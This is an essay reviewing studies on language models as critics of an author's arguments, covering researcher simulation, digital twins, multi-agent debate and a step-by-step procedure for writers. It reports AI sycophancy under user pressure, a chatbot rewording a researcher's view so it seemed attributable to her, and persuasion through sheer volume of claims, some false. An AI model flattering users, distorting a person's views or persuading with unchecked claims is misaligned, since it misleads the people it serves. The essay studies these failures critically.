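A model can easily copy someone's favourite words and methods. Playing a critic is harder because the model has to work out what that person would say about an argument they have never discussed. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested whether models could simulate prominent AI researchers in this way. They gave models a researcher's earlier papers and asked them to approach a new problem as that researcher would. Three senior doctoral students then judged 100 outputs for each method.

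The judges thought GPT-5.1 had carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases when it had only the researcher's papers on other topics, and in 4% when it had papers on the same topic. For a large Qwen model, the figures were 0% and 1%. Most of the other outputs imitated the researcher's past work, or tried to go further and failed. The judges agreed only moderately, and a human colleague might also fail such a demanding test, but these results are still a reason not to publish a model's guess under a real person's name.

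The model may instead produce something close to an average. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the real people's in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. A model given only basic facts such as age, sex and political party scored 0.746, a model given nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were slightly better at capturing how people differed from each other, but the correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where many models' predictions stayed close to how people in general would answer.

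This problem is worst for unusual opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 people's opinions on a public question, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. So an author who only asks a model what critics would say about a training method will probably get the most common complaint. If the critic represents a small school of thought, the author should give the model that school's own texts.

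The choice of judges also matters. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chatbot that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden partners and had to pick the real author. They picked the chatbot over a friend who was pretending to be the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the chatbot in 13 of 20. Both results could have come from guessing, so the chatbot may be very good or the study may be too small. The paper describes another project in which imitations fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances. This is another reason for an Ideological Turing Test to use judges who know the opposing view well.

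### Checking a view against someone's writings

Alignment researchers seem to have published little about using models to criticise their own arguments, but one forum exchange shows how much the results depend on the prompt. It concerned Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Yudkowsky had attacked in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. One commenter said that a few years earlier Cotra had said things close to two views that somebody else had described unflatteringly: that good scientists should refuse to speculate about new risks from vastly superhuman AI, and that people worried about AI should coordinate to play down their concerns.

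A second commenter remembered nothing like this, so they asked ChatGPT to search her forecast and her other writings, and reported that it had found nothing. The first commenter read the same transcript and disagreed, because ChatGPT had written that there were resonances with both views, though no direct endorsements. They then asked ChatGPT to reword the two views so that somebody might endorse them. The second view became advice to be selective and disciplined in presenting concerns, and ChatGPT gave this version a "strong yes".

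The second commenter pointed out that a typical piece of evidence was Cotra's concern that a report might attract more interest in building powerful AI if it looked too polished. That has little to do with hiding one's fears, and the first commenter agreed that the quotation was mostly irrelevant. But the first commenter's impression came partly from memories of private conversations, which ChatGPT couldn't search, and neither commenter changed their mind about Cotra.

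The rewording changed the view into one that was easier to attribute to her. An author who asks a model for a "reasonable version" of a critic's position could change it in the same way without noticing. It is safer to ask for the exact passages that support a claim and then read them, as the second commenter did.

### What happens when the author argues back?

Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when the evidence doesn't justify it. A sycophantic critic would raise a good objection and then accept a bad reply. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and kept pressing for a particular answer. The models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations, and 94% of these failures appeared after the first reply. An author who reads only the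 model's opening objection could easily overestimate how well the model will resist bad replies.

An instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. It also made the models colder towards upset users, but this hardly matters to someone who wants an objection to a theory. The rates without the instruction are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy. The conversations were also about everyday topics, such as a dispute with a colleague, so nobody knows how often models would give way in an argument about alignment.

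A model isn't always wrong to drop its objection, since the objection may have been a bad one. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With room for a long reply, one model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Its first answers were right 66% of the time, and the changes raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. With room for only a short reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly.

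Whether the challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons, the challenge helps when its original accuracy is below:

c ÷ (c + k)

For this model, the threshold is 43.2 ÷ 56.8, or about 76%. Suppose a critic's objections are right 85% of the time, roughly as in the peer-review study, and the same rates apply. Asking "are you sure?" without giving a reason would then reduce the share of right positions to about 80%. The rates for objections may be quite different, but the better the critic is, the more an author can lose by challenging it this way.

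*Not One Belief* (2026), however, reports that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. So a writer who disagrees with a model's objection should say why, and shouldn't count it as a win when the model backs down unless the reason was good.

Models can also disagree so politely that the user misses the disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes how they mix corrections with hedges and phrases of agreement, and suggests that people may keep a mistaken belief as a result. The dialogue's author can ask the model to state its objection in one plain sentence.

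### Losing to a persuasive model

The author could also make the opposite mistake of giving up a sound view because the model argued so well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI systems and human persuaders used text chat to try to change people's minds about British political issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

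The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Feeling that you lost the argument is therefore poor evidence that the objection was right.

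These people were mostly not experts on the issues, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them. An alignment theorist discussing their own theory may be harder to persuade, but it still makes sense to ask the model for one short objection at a time and to check the objection's claims before replying. The model can reason at length first, as Lee's results suggest it should, as long as it shows the author only the conclusion. Even with this limit, the model could still sway the author, because the restricted AI changed people's minds about as much as a trained debater did.

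Waiting before changing the theory may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An author who still finds an objection convincing weeks later has a somewhat better reason to act on it, although people can forget good arguments too.

A language model can write the favoured speaker's replies as fluently as the critic's objections. An author who lets it do so may become more convinced of what they already believed, and will get less practice than if they had written the replies themselves.

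### Models as devil's advocates in groups

Some experiments have tested whether a model can improve people's decisions by arguing against them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put 414 people into groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person knew some facts that the others didn't, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The model wasn't told which candidate was best.

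All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without help and 56.5% of groups with the model. But the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same groups also received summaries and prompts. Groups with the model were also unanimous much more often, and only unanimous groups could count as correct, so part of the improvement may have come from helping people agree.

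One argument for using a model is that it can spare a person the awkward role of critic. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people who have to argue against their own beliefs may do so superficially. A model may make a better case, but everyone still knows it is playing a role, just as they knew Nemeth's devil's advocates were.

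Other studies have looked mainly at how people feel. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 groups in which three "senior" members outnumbered one "junior" member who disagreed. Counterarguments from a model improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. When junior members could also have the model present their objections as its own, they took part more but felt less safe. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member was glad not to be the only one with a different opinion, while another doubted that the model was worth the mental effort.

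The hiring experiment is the most relevant of these to someone writing alone, because its task had a right answer. But its participants improved partly by learning facts from each other, which a solitary author can't do.

### Models that argue with themselves

A model can also write both sides, which resembles a constructed dialogue. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) studies models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It attributes much of their success to something like a debate between several perspectives within that reasoning. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, the reasoning became more conversational. Models first trained on conversations also improved faster than models first trained on monologues.

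Separate copies of a model, however, can add very little. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which five copies of a small reasoning model debated difficult questions. The copies mostly agreed before the debate began, and after one round their answers were so similar that they were equivalent to only about 1.02 independent debaters. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of models replaying real human discussions also reach more agreement than the humans did.

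It is also unsafe to let a model decide which side won. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but made no reliable difference to three other commercial models or to any of the open ones.

This research is weak evidence about human writers. The models that became more conversational had practised on problems with known answers, and training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. A theorist who writes a dialogue about future AI gets no such feedback. The five copies resemble a writer more closely, because they all share the same knowledge, as do the characters in a dialogue written by one person. But a writer can stop halfway through, read a critic's paper and return with something new to say.

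### Write your own objections first

If the model writes all the objections, the author may get a better dialogue but little practice in finding flaws. The order of work can prevent this. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes an earlier system called Deliberative AI, in which the person and the AI each state a view before they discuss their differences. A dialogue writer can do something similar:

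1. Before opening the chatbot, write down the claim, the probability that it is true, every objection you can think of and your best replies.
2. Start a new conversation and give the model the claim without revealing which side you favour. Ask for its five strongest objections, each in one sentence and with a source.
3. Mark each objection as one you already had, one you had in a weaker form or one you missed.
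4. Check the ones you missed, and discard any that rest on a mistake.
5. Write your own reply to each remaining objection. Then show it to the model, with an instruction to withdraw the objection only if the reply contains a fact or argument that defeats it.
6. Judge the result yourself after a break, or ask someone who holds the opposing view. Record the new probability and keep a list of what you missed.

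In the dialogue about the instruction-following assistant, for example, the model's list might include an objection to an assumption both speakers shared, that an assistant has one main aim. The author would mark this objection as one they had missed. If the author had read the model's list first, the objection might have seemed obvious, and they would not have learned that they couldn't find it alone.

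Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on people who write dialogues. An author can run a rough test by counting the good objections they missed in each dialogue. If the number falls over ten dialogues on comparable subjects, they are probably getting better at finding objections, at least the kind that models raise.
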